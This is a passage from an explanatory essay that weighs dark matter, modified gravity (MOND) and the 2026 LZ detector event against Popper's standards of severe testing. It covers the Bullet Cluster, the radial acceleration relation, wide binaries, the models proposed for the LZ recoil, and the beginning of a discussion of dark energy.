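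Merritt describes the mass as displaced from the galaxies as well as from the gas. He suggests that it could be undetected ordinary matter, which a supporter of Milgrom would already expect in large clusters. Newer maps count against the displacement from the galaxies. *Mapping dark matter in the Bullet Cluster using JWST imaging and spectroscopy* (Rihtaršič, Bradač and colleagues, 2026) uses 135 images of 27 distant galaxies with well-known distances. It places the centre of the smaller cluster's mass about 13,000 light years from its brightest galaxy, a tiny distance for a cluster. *A High-Caliber View of the Bullet Cluster* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that mass follows light, but still finds that the clumps in the larger cluster line up with its brightest galaxies. It also suggests that the collision may have been more complicated than a meeting of two clusters.

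The close match between mass and galaxies limits how often dark matter particles can hit each other, but the limit is uncertain. Researchers first put it at 1.25 square centimetres per gram of dark matter, and a later analysis relaxed it to 2. Cha and colleagues give 0.2, using a method that Rihtaršič and colleagues consider harder to apply than people first assumed. Until astronomers agree on the limit, a defender of dark matter who needs a few collisions to explain another observation can still assume them.

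The Bullet Cluster was a severe test of the claim that gravity follows the matter we can see. It was a much weaker test of the rest of the cosmological hypothesis, because the offset would look much the same whatever the average density of dark matter, and ordinary matter in compact, dark objects would also have passed through the collision.

### Which hypothesis passed the tests?

Merritt and his critics are mostly judging different hypotheses, as the table shows.

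| Hypothesis | What it rules out | New and severe tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Halo: unseen mass supplies whatever is missing | Speeds lower than visible matter implies | None |
| Particle: the unseen mass consists of elementary particles | Very little while the strength of the interaction is unknown | A confirmed laboratory detection would count |
| Cosmological: cold, nearly collisionless matter with one average density | Most patterns of microwave peaks, galaxy clustering and lensing | The clustering peak and the lensing of the microwave background; the later microwave peaks and the Bullet Cluster with reservations |

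Merritt is right about the halo hypothesis. He is wrong if he means that no form of dark matter has met Popper's third requirement, because the clustering peak alone meets it. His criticism of the early history still holds, since cosmologists repeatedly adjusted the model before 2003 and the lithium discrepancy remains.

The success of the cosmological hypothesis gives some support to halos. If cold dark matter exists in the amount inferred from the microwave background, it must have gathered into clumps, and galaxies should lie inside them. The vague claim that some unseen planet disturbs Uranus gained support in the same way when Galle found Neptune. Astronomers thus have good reason to believe that galaxies have halos, but that reason comes from cosmology rather than from orbital speeds.

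The comparison with Neptune fails in one respect. Galle's sighting identified the body pulling on Uranus, but the cosmological tests do not show that a particular galaxy has the halo calculated for it. For this reason, Merritt treats the dark matter in galaxies and the dark matter of the early universe as separate ideas. Simulations are supposed to connect the two, and the model depends most on adjustable numbers in making that connection. The tests also show only how the unseen component behaves, because any other substance or field that was cold, nearly collisionless and equally dense in the early universe would have produced the same peaks.

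## Modified gravity judged by the same rule

In 1983 Milgrom kept the assumption that galaxies contain no large amount of unseen matter and changed Newton's laws instead. His theory, called modified Newtonian dynamics or MOND, uses only the visible matter to predict how fast the stars in a particular galaxy will orbit. The halo hypothesis does not predict these speeds.

### The postulates and the outer speed

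When astronomers measured the outer parts of galaxies in the 1970s, they were testing Newton's laws at very low accelerations for the first time. Milgrom proposed that the laws fail there. Merritt restates his postulates roughly as follows:

- Newton's law relating force to acceleration holds when the gravitational acceleration is large enough and fails when it is small enough.
- When it is very small, the actual acceleration a is related to the acceleration gₙ that Newton's theory predicts by a²/a₀ = gₙ. Here a₀ is a new constant of nature.
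- The change from one behaviour to the other happens at accelerations around a₀.

Milgrom's constant, a₀, is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. A body accelerating from rest at this rate would take about 260 years to reach one metre per second.

The speed of the outermost stars follows in four steps:

1. Far outside a galaxy's visible matter, which has mass M, Newton's theory gives gₙ = GM/r².
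2. By the second postulate a² = a₀GM/r², so a = √(GMa₀)/r.
3. A star in a circular orbit accelerates at V²/r.
4. Setting the two accelerations equal removes r and leaves V² = √(GMa₀), or V⁴ = GMa₀.

For a galaxy whose visible matter has the mass of 60 billion Suns, GMa₀ is about 9.6 × 10²⁰ in metric units, and its fourth root is 176 kilometres per second. The formula doesn't include the distance from the centre, so the speed is the same at any large radius.

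The postulates leave open exactly how the acceleration changes around a₀. The American astronomer Stacy McGaugh suggested a formula in 2008 that fits the data well:

a = gₙ/(1 − e^(−√(gₙ/a₀)))

The table applies it to the same galaxy, with all the visible matter inside the smallest distance and, for simplicity, treated as a sphere.

| Distance from the centre (light years) | 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
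|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton, visible matter only (km/s) | 168 | 118 | 84 | 59 |
| Milgrom, visible matter only (km/s) | 217 | 196 | 186 | 181 |

Farther out, the speed in the bottom row approaches 176. Milgrom designed his theory to produce constant speeds, so by Worrall's principle those speeds do not support it.

### Predictions that succeeded

Under Milgrom's equation V⁴ = GMa₀, a galaxy's outer rotation speed depends only on its visible mass. If one galaxy has sixteen times the visible mass of another, its outer stars should orbit twice as fast. In the standard model the dark matter halo mostly determines the outer speed, so there was no reason to expect such a strict rule. Merritt reports that the best-fitting line for a sample of observed disc galaxies is indistinguishable from Milgrom's prediction.

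Brent Tully and Richard Fisher had shown in 1977 that brighter spiral galaxies rotate faster, so Merritt slightly overstates the case when he says that nobody knew of such a relation before 1983. Milgrom went further by predicting that a galaxy's total visible mass, including gas that gives off no starlight, is proportional to exactly the fourth power of its rotation speed. Small galaxies with more gas than stars were therefore a good test, and McGaugh found in 2011 that 47 gas-rich galaxies obey the relation.

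Milgrom's second main prediction covers every point in a galaxy, not only the outskirts. The actual acceleration at any point should depend only on the Newtonian acceleration there, and in the same way in every galaxy. In 2016 McGaugh, Federico Lelli and James Schombert tested this with 2,693 points in 153 galaxies. They calculated gₙ from the observed stars and gas, calculated a from the measured speed as V²/r, and plotted one against the other. The points lie along a single curve, which astronomers call the radial acceleration relation.

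Milgrom's theory could easily have failed this test. If two galaxies with the same visible matter had different halos, their points would have fallen on different curves. Milgrom had predicted a single curve and its two ends, but not the shape of its middle, so that shape does not count in his favour. But once astronomers know the shape, they can use it to calculate the speeds in other galaxies. According to Merritt, these calculations are accurate to 13 per cent on average.

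The theory's success is most surprising in faint galaxies where, on the standard account, dark matter outweighs everything else at every distance. Milgrom's theory gets their orbital speeds right from the stars and gas alone, though a cosmologist would expect the speeds to have little to do with either. Even small features match, since a bump in a galaxy's brightness comes with a bump in its orbital speeds. The theory also gives the right up-and-down motion of stars near the Sun without the adjustments that halo models needed.

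These are new and severe tests in Popper's sense. Even Duerr and Wolf, who reject the theory, agree that many of its new predictions have succeeded and that it predicts better than the standard model on the scale of galaxies.

### Independent measurements of one constant

Milgrom's theory has one adjustable number, which astronomers can measure in several ways. The table gives some of the results Merritt collects. Another of Milgrom's predictions, the central density relation, connects the visible matter at the centre of a galaxy with the amount of dark matter that astronomers would infer there using Newton's laws.

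| Relation used | Galaxies | a₀ (10⁻¹⁰ m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and outer speed (1991) | 10 | 1.21 ± 0.24 |
| Mass and outer speed (2011) | 47 | 1.24 ± 0.14 |
| Mass and outer speed (2016) | 118 | 1.29 ± 0.06 |
| Central density (2016) | 135 | 1.27 ± 0.05 |
| Radial acceleration (2015) | 74 | 1.21 ± 0.03 |
| Radial acceleration (2016) | 153 | 1.20 ± 0.02, with a further ± 0.24 for systematic errors |

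A row used to set a₀ can no longer count as evidence for the theory, but the other rows can still test it because nobody used them to build it. For example, setting a₀ to 1.21 from the radial accelerations gives outer speeds within 2 per cent of those given by 1.29. The results therefore meet the standard of use-novelty, which halo models fitted galaxy by galaxy cannot meet.

Merritt compares this agreement with the many determinations of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, which convinced physicists that atoms exist. He concedes elsewhere, however, that the methods for a₀ are less diverse. Almost all use orbital speeds in disc galaxies, and some of the samples overlap, so an error common to such measurements would affect most of the rows. The agreement supports the claim that disc galaxies obey one law with one constant, but it is weaker evidence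 that this law is a law of gravity.

Merritt also criticises how cosmologists treat awkward evidence. In his 2017 paper he writes that textbooks and review articles rarely describe the standard model's discrepancies as refutations, presenting them instead as unsolved problems. His 2022 essay adds that few cosmology textbooks acknowledge that dark matter is a postulate. He counts ignoring the result of a severe test as a conventionalist stratagem, a variant of doubting the experimenter. By that standard, an author who left out the acceleration relation would be using a stratagem, though the omission would not be evidence about gravity.

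### Two early repairs

MOND needed repairs from the start. Milgrom knew of open clusters, loose groups of stars in the Milky Way whose stars accelerate relative to one another by less than a₀. His postulates implied that these stars should move faster than Newton's laws predict, but they did not. He therefore proposed that the cluster's acceleration in the galaxy's gravity also counts. If the total exceeds a₀, the cluster behaves almost as Newton predicted.

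Milgrom introduced this external field effect to fix a particular failure, but it has testable consequences elsewhere. Stars at the edge of a galaxy with massive neighbours should orbit slightly more slowly than stars in a similar isolated galaxy. General relativity rules this out, because in that theory a freely falling system's internal motions do not depend on the field it falls through. In 2020, Kyu-Hyun Chae and colleagues reported detecting the effect in galaxies. If the detection survives further checks, the repair will have passed a new test.

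In 1984 the astrophysicist James Felten pointed out another fault, this one theoretical. Suppose two isolated bodies, one four times as massive as the other, attract each other at very low acceleration. Each accelerates in proportion to the square root of the other's mass, so the lighter body's acceleration is twice the heavier one's. Force is mass times acceleration, so the force on the heavier body is twice the force on the lighter one. Because the forces do not balance, the pair would speed up through empty space with nothing pushing it.

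In the same year, Jacob Bekenstein and Milgrom rewrote the theory as a field theory that conserves momentum. The new equations keep the successful predictions for galaxies, and the external field effect follows from them without a separate assumption. This repair connected two parts of the theory and did not make it harder to refute, so calling the repair ad hoc seems unfair.

### Missing mass in galaxy clusters

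Milgrom's theory still needs some unseen matter. Merritt reports that it correctly predicts motions in galaxy clusters with little gas. In large clusters with a lot of gas, it can require twice the mass that astronomers see.

Milgrom suggested in 2008 that these clusters contain ordinary gas that nobody has detected. The suggestion has some background support, because astronomers in the 1980s had already been surprised by how much hot gas large clusters contain. But astronomers infer the amount of undetected gas from the discrepancy it has to explain, as they do with the mass of a halo. Until someone finds the gas, the hypothesis is like the Vulcan hypothesis before astronomers searched for the planet.

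Robert Sanders proposed that neutrinos have much larger masses than most physicists expected. This proposal was more testable because laboratories can measure neutrino masses, and the measurements have probably ruled it out, according to Duerr and Wolf. In 2009, Garry Angus turned to another, hypothetical kind, the sterile neutrino, with a mass of 11 electronvolts. Such particles would move too fast to collect in single galaxies, so they would not affect Milgrom's successes there. They would also be dark matter, and nobody has detected them.

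The standard model has a related problem in clusters, where it predicts 1.5 to 2 times as much ordinary matter as astronomers observe. Clusters are therefore a poor argument for the standard model over Milgrom's theory, but the shared difficulty does not justify the repairs to either one.

### The microwave background

In 1999 McGaugh assumed that there is no cold dark matter and predicted the pattern in the microwave background. Using the density of ordinary matter that cosmologists then accepted, he predicted that the second peak would be much lower than the first, with a larger difference than the standard model implied. Measurements published over the next few years agreed with him. Merritt calls this the only attempt he knows of to test a prediction against those data, but he overlooks the later tests of the standard model.

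The prediction was risky, and its success surprised cosmologists, but it did not come from Milgrom's postulates. As Duerr and Wolf point out, it follows for any expanding universe of the usual kind that contains that density of ordinary matter and no dark matter. Without dark matter, the third peak should also be lower than the second, but it turned out to be about as high. McGaugh's hypothesis therefore passed one severe test and failed another.

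### Relativistic versions and their added fields

Milgrom's original theory, like Newton's, cannot describe the bending of light or the expansion of the universe. It needs a relativistic version, which physicists have had great difficulty finding. Bekenstein's 2004 version adds a scalar field, which has a single value at each point, and a vector field, which also has a direction. It contains three new adjustable constants and a function that the theory does not specify. Bekenstein arranged these fields to reproduce Milgrom's results in galaxies and the observed bending of light.

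A new consequence of his theory was that gravitational waves and light travel at different speeds. In 2017 astronomers detected both from a collision of two neutron stars about 130 million light years away. The waves and the light arrived within two seconds of each other, so their speeds differ by no more than about one part in 10¹⁵, which refuted the theory.

Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a replacement for Bekenstein's theory in 2021. They turned some of the constants in an extended version of that theory into functions of the scalar field, and restricted the functions so that gravitational waves travel at the speed of light. They made further choices so that, in the universe as a whole, the energy density of the new fields falls in inverse proportion to volume, as the density of cold dark matter does. In galaxies the fields have almost no energy of their own and only change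 the strength of gravity. The theory fits the peaks of the microwave background and the clustering of galaxies.

Merritt argues that the modified theory of gravity is no more contrived than the standard model. He notes that it fits the microwave background for a range of values of its constants, while the standard model fits only if its constants are close to particular values. This is a weak defence by Popper's standards, because a theory that fits the same data for a range of constants rules out less than one that fits only for a few. Merritt also credits the modified theory with explaining why a₀ is close to the speed of light times the expansion rate of the universe divided by 2π, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Duerr and Wolf regard the match as a coincidence.

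Skordis and Złośnik's theory was built to match the speed of gravitational waves, the microwave background and the motions in galaxies, so by the principle that Merritt uses against halos, none of these matches can count in its favour. Duerr and Wolf add that Merritt himself concedes that the relativistic versions of Milgrom's idea have not led to new facts that were then confirmed. The theory may still have testable consequences for black holes and for the waves given off by colliding stars, but physicists have barely studied these consequences. Skordis and Złośnik have shown how Milgrom's idea can be made consistent with the cosmological data, but their theory has not yet passed a new and severe test.

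### Wide binary stars and the Solar System

Pairs of stars that orbit each other at great distances provide a test that dark matter halos do not complicate. The Sun's gravity falls to a₀ at about 7,000 times the Earth's distance from it, and many pairs of stars are farther apart than that. Dark matter is spread too thinly to affect them, so the standard model predicts that they move as Newton's laws require. Milgrom's theory predicts relative speeds only about 20 per cent higher, because the Milky Way's gravitational field weakens the effect.

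The European satellite Gaia has measured the motions of many such pairs. In 2023 Chae analysed about 26,500 of them and found that accelerations at the largest separations were about 40 per cent above Newton's prediction, as Milgrom's theory implies. Indranil Banik and colleagues analysed 8,611 pairs, found that Newton's law fits them well, and excluded Milgrom's prediction with very high confidence.

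Chae and Banik's group disagree mainly about hidden third stars, which make a pair appear to move too fast. Chae estimated how common they are from closer pairs, where both theories make the same predictions, while Banik's group estimated this together with the law of gravity from the wider pairs. The dispute was still unresolved in 2025. Gaia's next data release, planned for December 2026, should help because repeated measurements of each star's position can reveal unseen companions. Until then, neither side can claim a success or a refutation that the other must accept.

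In the Solar System, the planets' accelerations are far larger than a₀. Saturn's is about 500,000 times a₀, and McGaugh's formula implies no measurable departure from Newton there. But in the usual field theories, the external field effect means that the Milky Way's pull slightly distorts the Sun's gravity even among the planets. Radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft, which orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017, showed no such distortion. Harry Desmond, Aurélien Hees and Benoit Famaey calculated in 2024 that the transition from Newtonian to modified gravity needed to fit the galaxies conflicts with the Cassini data at 8.7σ.

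A defender can make the transition sharper, but the same function must also fit the galaxies, and it then fits them less well. Another option is to change the law of motion instead of the law of gravity, since such theories need not predict the distortion. Milgrom's first papers already included this option, so nobody invented it to escape the Cassini result. But physicists have worked on it much less, and choosing it now would be an advance only if it led to a successful new prediction.

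### Which theory is more ad hoc?

When Duerr and Wolf judge Milgrom's theory the more ad hoc of the two, they mean that it coheres badly with other knowledge. Dark matter does fairly well by that standard, because general relativity allows any kind of matter. Milgrom's theory does badly:

- Its original form violates the conservation of momentum, energy and angular momentum.
- It contains a function that nothing in the theory determines, apart from its behaviour at the two extremes.
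- The external field effect contradicts a principle that experiments support well.
- The relativistic versions have extra fields that physicists added only to avoid conflict with observation.

Critics also argue that Popper's own standards count against Milgrom's law, since the bending of light and the motion of Mercury refute it. But the same observations refute Newton's law, which astronomers still use to calculate halos. The critics' real objection is that Milgrom's law, unlike Newton's, is not yet known to be a good approximation to an accepted theory.

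Someone who judges theories by Popper's demand for success can reply that coherence with accepted theories is a poor guide when those theories are in question. Vulcan cohered well with Newton's mechanics, and general relativity fitted badly with much that physicists believed in 1915. Duerr and Wolf partly agree. They list Vulcan among the hypotheses that were wrong despite not being very ad hoc, and they describe avoiding ad hoc hypotheses as a stopgap for when more compelling reasons, especially empirical ones, are lacking. Such reasons exist for galaxies, because the 1983 postulates made several correct predictions that nobody had reason to expect.

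This reply protects only the 1983 postulates. The undetected gas, the sterile neutrino and the added fields have had no new successes, so they fail both Popper's demand and the demand for coherence. Milgrom's theory therefore has the better record in galaxies, and cold dark matter has the better record in the early universe. Deciding which is more ad hoc overall would require weighing success in galaxies against success in cosmology, and neither account of ad hocness provides a way to do that.

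### Comparing the theories for nearness to the truth

Merritt argues that we cannot settle the matter by asking which theory is closer to the truth. Milgrom's theory is less developed, with perhaps two dozen researchers, so comparing it with dark matter on the early universe would be misleading. Comparing them only on galaxies does not help either, because the two sides reach agreement with the data in different ways. Milgrom's theory predicts the speeds in a given galaxy, while researchers who simulate dark matter adjust their models until typical galaxies look right. Their success depends on ingenuity, computing time and funding.

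In *The Application of Popperian Methodology to Contemporary Cosmology*, Lazutkina attempts a narrow version of the comparison, using the speeds of stars inside the small galaxies that orbit the Milky Way. She applies the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto's measures of truthlikeness, which gauge how far a theory's answer lies from the true one. She also uses a generalised correspondence principle to examine how each theory relates to its predecessor. Milgrom's theory does well on this point because it was designed to give Newton's results at high accelerations.

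An example shows the difficulty Merritt raises. Suppose the measured speeds in a small galaxy are 10, 11 and 10 kilometres per second. Milgrom's theory, with nothing left to adjust, predicts 11, 12 and 11, so it is wrong by 1 each time. A halo fitted to the same galaxy matches all three speeds exactly. A measure of distance from the truth then ranks the halo higher, although a halo could have been fitted to almost any other speeds.

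Lazutkina could avoid this by counting only data that neither side had used. That would be a sensible comparison, but it would rely mostly on use-novelty. Merritt proposes judging the two groups by their methods, much as people can tell that questioning witnesses serves justice better than divination does, even without a perfect definition of justice. The analogy is limited because a group can follow a good method and still have a false theory. Judging by methods also does not always favour the same side, since cosmologists predicted the peak in galaxy clustering before anyone had measured it.

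## The search for dark matter particles and the 2026 LZ event

Most cosmologists think dark matter consists of elementary particles, and physicists have searched for them in laboratories since the 1980s. They wait for a passing particle to strike an atomic nucleus hard enough to register in a detector.

### How a detector looks for dark matter

The orbits of stars and gas imply a dark matter density near the Sun of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 GeV per cubic centimetre. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is about the mass of a proton.) If each particle has a mass of 100 GeV, the lower density corresponds to three particles per litre. At a few hundred kilometres a second, about 70,000 of them would cross each square centimetre every second.

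Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting dark matter*, multiply this flow by the number of nuclei and by the cross-section, the target area that each nucleus presents. Over a time t, the expected number of collisions is:

N = (ρ/M) × v × n × σ × t

Here ρ is the density of dark matter, M the mass of one particle, v its speed, n the number of nuclei and σ the cross-section. Astronomers estimate ρ and v, and the experimenters know n and t, but nobody knows M or σ.

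LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a detector nearly a mile underground in South Dakota, holds ten tonnes of liquid xenon. A collision in the xenon produces a flash of light and frees some electrons. An electric field pulls the electrons to the top of the tank, where they cause a second flash. Most radioactive backgrounds strike an atom's electrons rather than its nucleus, and these collisions leave more free electrons. A weak second flash is therefore a sign that something hit a nucleus.

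The energy of the recoiling nucleus has an upper limit:

E = 2μ²v²/m, where μ = mM/(m + M)

Here m is the mass of the nucleus. The fastest particles that the galaxy's gravity can hold reach the Earth at roughly 800 kilometres a second. At that speed a particle of 100 GeV can give a xenon nucleus up to about 350 keV (a keV is a millionth of a GeV), a particle of 10 GeV about 10 keV, and a particle of 1 GeV only 0.1 keV. In the 2026 search LZ could detect only half of the recoils at 5.4 keV, according to *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026). Light particles could therefore strike the xenon often without being detected.

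### What a null result excludes

Suppose a detector has no background and records no recoils. If a hypothesis predicts an average of 2.3 recoils, the chance of recording none is 10 per cent. Physicists therefore exclude, at 90 per cent confidence, every combination of mass and cross-section that predicts more than 2.3. The limit is weak for light particles because they barely move the nucleus. It also weakens for very heavy ones, because doubling the mass halves the number of particles, so each collision has to be twice as likely to give the same count.

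Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure*, excluded cross-sections above 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres per proton or neutron for the simplest kind of interaction and a particle mass of 40 GeV. This is about 10²² times smaller than the area of a proton. The limit from PandaX-4T, a xenon detector in China, is about seven times weaker at the same mass. Both limits depend on auxiliary hypotheses about the galaxy. Experimenters usually assume a dark matter density of 0.3 GeV per cubic centimetre, and if the true density is 0.6, the correct limits are half the published values.

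Each point in the excluded region is a falsifiable hypothesis that failed its test. The general claim that dark matter consists of some particle, with some mass and cross-section, survives because its defenders can always propose a smaller cross-section. Popper pointed out that defenders of atoms could similarly say that atoms were too small to detect, until a theory gave an estimate of their size. In 1865 the Austrian physicist Josef Loschmidt used the theory of gases to estimate the diameter of a molecule at about a millionth of a millimetre. After that, an experiment able to resolve detail on that scale could have contradicted atomic theory.

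Some particle models do predict a specific cross-section. In the 1980s one candidate was a heavy neutrino that interacts through the ordinary weak nuclear force, whose strength physicists had already measured. In 1987 an early search with a germanium detector ruled it out as the main part of the galaxy's dark matter over a wide range of masses. Its supporters could not choose a smaller cross-section without giving up the model.

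The larger family of weakly interacting massive particles, or WIMPs, has no such limit. Kahlhoefer and colleagues note that the strength of the interaction depends heavily on the model, which makes both null and positive results hard to interpret. Neutrinos from the Sun may limit the search in practice, because they also make nuclei recoil. When LZ looked for particles of 3 to 9 GeV, it found no surplus but did detect these neutrinos. Dark matter that interacts much more weakly will be hard to tell from them. That would end this way of looking for WIMPs without counting against the claim that they exist.

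### The event of 16 June 2023

On 1 September 2026 LZ reported one event with the characteristics of a nuclear recoil of about 248 keV, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 23 keV each. The collaboration had monitored the central 4.71 tonnes of xenon in the tank for 220 days, an exposure of 2.84 tonne-years. It had already searched these data for the low-energy recoils that the simplest WIMPs should cause. For the new analysis it extended the energy range up to about 270 keV.

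The particle struck on 16 June 2023, about 27 centimetres from the wall of the tank. LZ expected only 0.0106 background events in the part of the data where the recoil lies. Lou and Lu (2026), in *Fermionic Dark Matter Absorption and the High-Energy Event in LUX-ZEPLIN*, list several backgrounds that LZ considered, including gamma rays that scatter twice but free measurable electrons only once, which LZ expected to contribute 0.005 events. Neutrons can also make a nucleus recoil, but detectors around the xenon catch about 92 per cent of them.

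LZ compared its data with 616 models of how dark matter might interact. The best model fit the data better than background alone at a significance of 3.4σ, which chance would produce about once in 3,000 tries. After allowing for the number of models tested, LZ gave a significance of 2.6σ, or about once in 200 tries. Physicists normally require 5σ before they announce a discovery.

Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) describes 2.6σ as a 0.5 per cent chance that known backgrounds explain the event. But about 0.5 per cent is the chance that a search would produce something this striking if only known backgrounds exist. The chance that known backgrounds explain this event also depends on how plausible the alternatives were beforehand. Rick Gaitskell, LZ's spokesperson, said, "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter."

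### Models made to fit one event

The simplest WIMPs cannot explain the event. A particle that transfers this much momentum no longer strikes the nucleus as a whole, so such collisions are extremely rare. One recoil of 248 keV would come with many weaker ones, but LZ's data at lower energies agree with the expected background. A dark matter model of the event therefore has to suppress the weak recoils. By 21 October, *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* (Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP, 2026) cited 109 papers on possible causes.

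In the most popular kind of model, dark matter has two states of slightly different mass, and the collision pushes the particle into the heavier one. David Tucker-Smith and Neal Weiner proposed this in 2001, long before the LZ event, to explain another puzzling signal. The extra mass uses up some of the collision's energy. If the particle has a mass of 1,000 GeV and the states differ by about 280 keV, the most easily produced xenon recoil is near 248 keV. To produce it, the particle must arrive at about 680 kilometres a second, twice the speed that an ordinary collision would need. Slower particles cause no recoils, which removes the weak ones.

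This model predicts a strong seasonal pattern. The Earth's motion round the Sun adds most to the Sun's motion through the galaxy in early June, so more particles reach the required speed then. The date of the LZ event fits this pattern but is only weak evidence for the model, because an event on a random date has about an 8 per cent chance of falling within two weeks of the peak.

Khan, Capozziello and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear interference versus dark sector excitation*, compare this model with one in which the particle stays the same and acts in opposite ways on protons and neutrons. In the second model, two effects inside the xenon nucleus nearly cancel at certain energies, so the calculated rate almost vanishes near 211 to 214 keV. It then rises and is about twice as high at 300 keV as at 248 keV. The rate changes by only a few per cent with the seasons. Recoils near 50 keV should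 be roughly nine to fourteen times as common as recoils near 248 keV, so more data should also turn up low-energy recoils.

A detector filled with argon would give different results for the two models. In the two-state model, the typical recoil energy is the mass difference times M/(M + m). With M at 1,000 GeV, this factor is 0.89 for xenon and 0.96 for argon, so the argon energy is 1.08 times the xenon energy. For the cancellation model, Khan and colleagues calculate that this ratio is 1.63 to 2.01, depending on how they describe the nucleus.

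But the figure of 1.08 is hard to use in practice. Argon nuclei are light, so a collision with one makes less energy available. With a difference of 280 keV, the particle would have to arrive at nearly 1,200 kilometres a second, too fast to stay bound to the galaxy. An argon detector should therefore see no such recoils from ordinary halo particles, which is a simpler prediction than the ratio. Nuclei heavier than xenon should respond more readily, and *Testing the inelastic dark matter interpretation of the LZ event* (2026) discusses experiments with heavy elements.

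Lou and Lu propose a much lighter particle, with a mass of 0.247 GeV, that a nucleus absorbs. The particle turns into a neutrino, and the energy released always gives a xenon nucleus about 248 keV. The same interaction should also have knocked single protons or neutrons out of nuclei roughly 40 to 106 times during LZ's exposure, though Lou and Lu expect LZ's selection rules to have discarded those events. The interaction should also release neutrons from carbon, but Lou and Lu found that data from KamLAND, a large detector in Japan, exclude the interaction strength they need.

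*A Vector-Like Lepton Interpretation* (Elahi and Schwaller, 2026) proposes a particle whose interaction with a nucleus depends on the nucleus's spin. The particle would normally also interact through the Higgs boson and cause too many weak recoils, so Elahi and Schwaller choose parameter values for which that interaction almost disappears. The particle could gather in the Sun and produce neutrinos. IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, already tests part of the range that would fit LZ's event.

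### The case for a misjudged background

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues leave dark matter aside and examine how well LZ knows its background. If the event was an ordinary collision with an electron, about 270 electrons escaped, compared with about 1,240 in a typical collision of that energy. In LZ's published simulation, the probability of such a large shortfall is about one in 8 million per collision.

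Calibration data show what typical collisions look like but give little information about shortfalls this rare. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues built other distributions that match the simulation to about one per cent in the ordinary range, yet differ in the probability of the extreme shortfall by more than a factor of 100,000. A departure of only 0.47 per cent from the simulation is enough for electron collisions alone to produce as much background as the total LZ quoted. That would raise the chance of an event only from about 1 to 2 per cent, so a larger departure would be needed to make the event unremarkable.

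LZ answers that heavier tails should also produce some intermediate events, and none appeared. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate that all their distributions predict well under one event in that gap, so finding none there doesn't settle the question. They do not claim that the event is background, but they identify calibration measurements that would show how common the extreme shortfalls are.

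| Proposal | What it predicts beyond the event | Position so far |
|---|---|---|
| Particle with two states | Strong peak in June; no matching recoils in argon | Open |
| Cancellation inside the nucleus | Weaker recoils; a rising rate up to 300 keV; little seasonal change | Open |
| Absorbed particle | Neutrons knocked out of carbon | KamLAND data exclude the proposed strength |
| Spin-dependent interaction | Neutrinos from the Sun | IceCube excludes part of the range |
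| Misjudged background | More extreme shortfalls in calibration data | Open |

All five proposals meet Popper's second requirement, because each has consequences that physicists can check without waiting for another such event. None has met the third, which is to pass a new and severe test. The first event does not count as a success, because the theorists chose the masses, splittings and strengths after they knew the result. By Worrall's principle, the event does not support those choices, even though a model adjusted to predict one event on average gives a 37 per cent chance of exactly one, against about 1 per cent for background, which makes Popper's ratio about 35.

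One event also provides little evidence for choosing between the models. Palmisano, Tammaro and Tesi (2026), in *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events*, calculated the odds that the collision released energy from dark matter rather than using some up to reach a heavier state. They found odds of between 3 to 1 and 6.5 to 1 in favour of release, depending on the interaction and the assumed prior probabilities.

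### Does a single event count?

Popper wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". He required an effect to be reproducible and the hypothesis describing it to pass tests of its own. For LZ, the hypothesis would be that something other than known backgrounds makes xenon nuclei recoil at around 250 keV about once every three tonne-years. So far, no test has corroborated it. Popper's exemption for one-off errors of measurement would let physicists set the event aside for now. But LZ published enough detail for outsiders to criticise its analysis, as he asked of reports that nobody can repeat at will.

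Repetition in one laboratory may not be enough either. DAMA/LIBRA, an experiment in Italy, has recorded a yearly rise and fall in its signal for more than two decades. Kahlhoefer and colleagues do not count this as a detection, because under most common assumptions it conflicts with many other sensitive experiments. Tucker-Smith and Weiner devised the two-state particle to remove that conflict.

XENONnT in Italy and PandaX-4T also use liquid xenon. If either recorded a similar event, a fault peculiar to LZ would be an unlikely explanation, though a misunderstood property of xenon might still be the cause. In November 2026 Kahlhoefer and colleagues wrote that the search had not yet produced a conclusive detection, and *Quantifying the Impact of Galactic Dark Matter Halo Models on LZ Results* (2026) said that the LZ event does not yet establish one.

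LZ can also test the effect alone. Its planned total of 1,000 days of data would add about 10 tonne-years if it keeps using the same amount of xenon. At one event per 2.84 tonne-years, LZ should see three or four more, and the chance of seeing none is about 3 per cent. If it sees none, a defender could say that the true rate is ten times lower and that the first event was luck. At that rate LZ had about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an event in the first 220 days, and has a 70 per cent chance of seeing none in the rest. The theorists can rule out this defence by stating a minimum rate before LZ analyses the remaining data.

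## Dark energy, constant or changing

Physicists can search for dark matter particles with detectors, but nobody knows how to build a detector for dark energy. Astronomers infer dark energy from how the universe expands and how quickly gravity has gathered matter into clumps.

### The supernovae of 1998

Light stretches as it crosses an expanding universe. If its wavelength has grown by half, its redshift is 0.5, and the universe was two thirds (1/1.5) of its present size when the light set out. This fraction is the scale factor, a, which equals 1/(1 + z) for a redshift z.

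Matter attracts matter, so most cosmologists expected the expansion of the universe to be slowing down. Two teams set out to measure the change using type Ia supernovae, a kind of exploding star. These explosions are almost equally bright once astronomers correct for their colour and for how quickly they fade, so a fainter one is farther away. If the expansion has slowed, it was faster in the past and took less time to stretch the wavelength of a supernova's light by half than it would have at a constant rate. The light has then travelled a shorter distance, and the supernova looks brighter.

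The table compares the apparent brightness of a supernova at redshift 0.5 in four universes that expand at the same rate today. The brightness in the first universe is set to 100. The critical density is the total density at which space is flat.

| Contents | Brightness |
|---|---|
| Matter at the critical density | 100 |
| Matter at 30 per cent of the critical density | 84 |
| Nothing | 78 |
| 30 per cent matter, 70 per cent cosmological constant | 69 |

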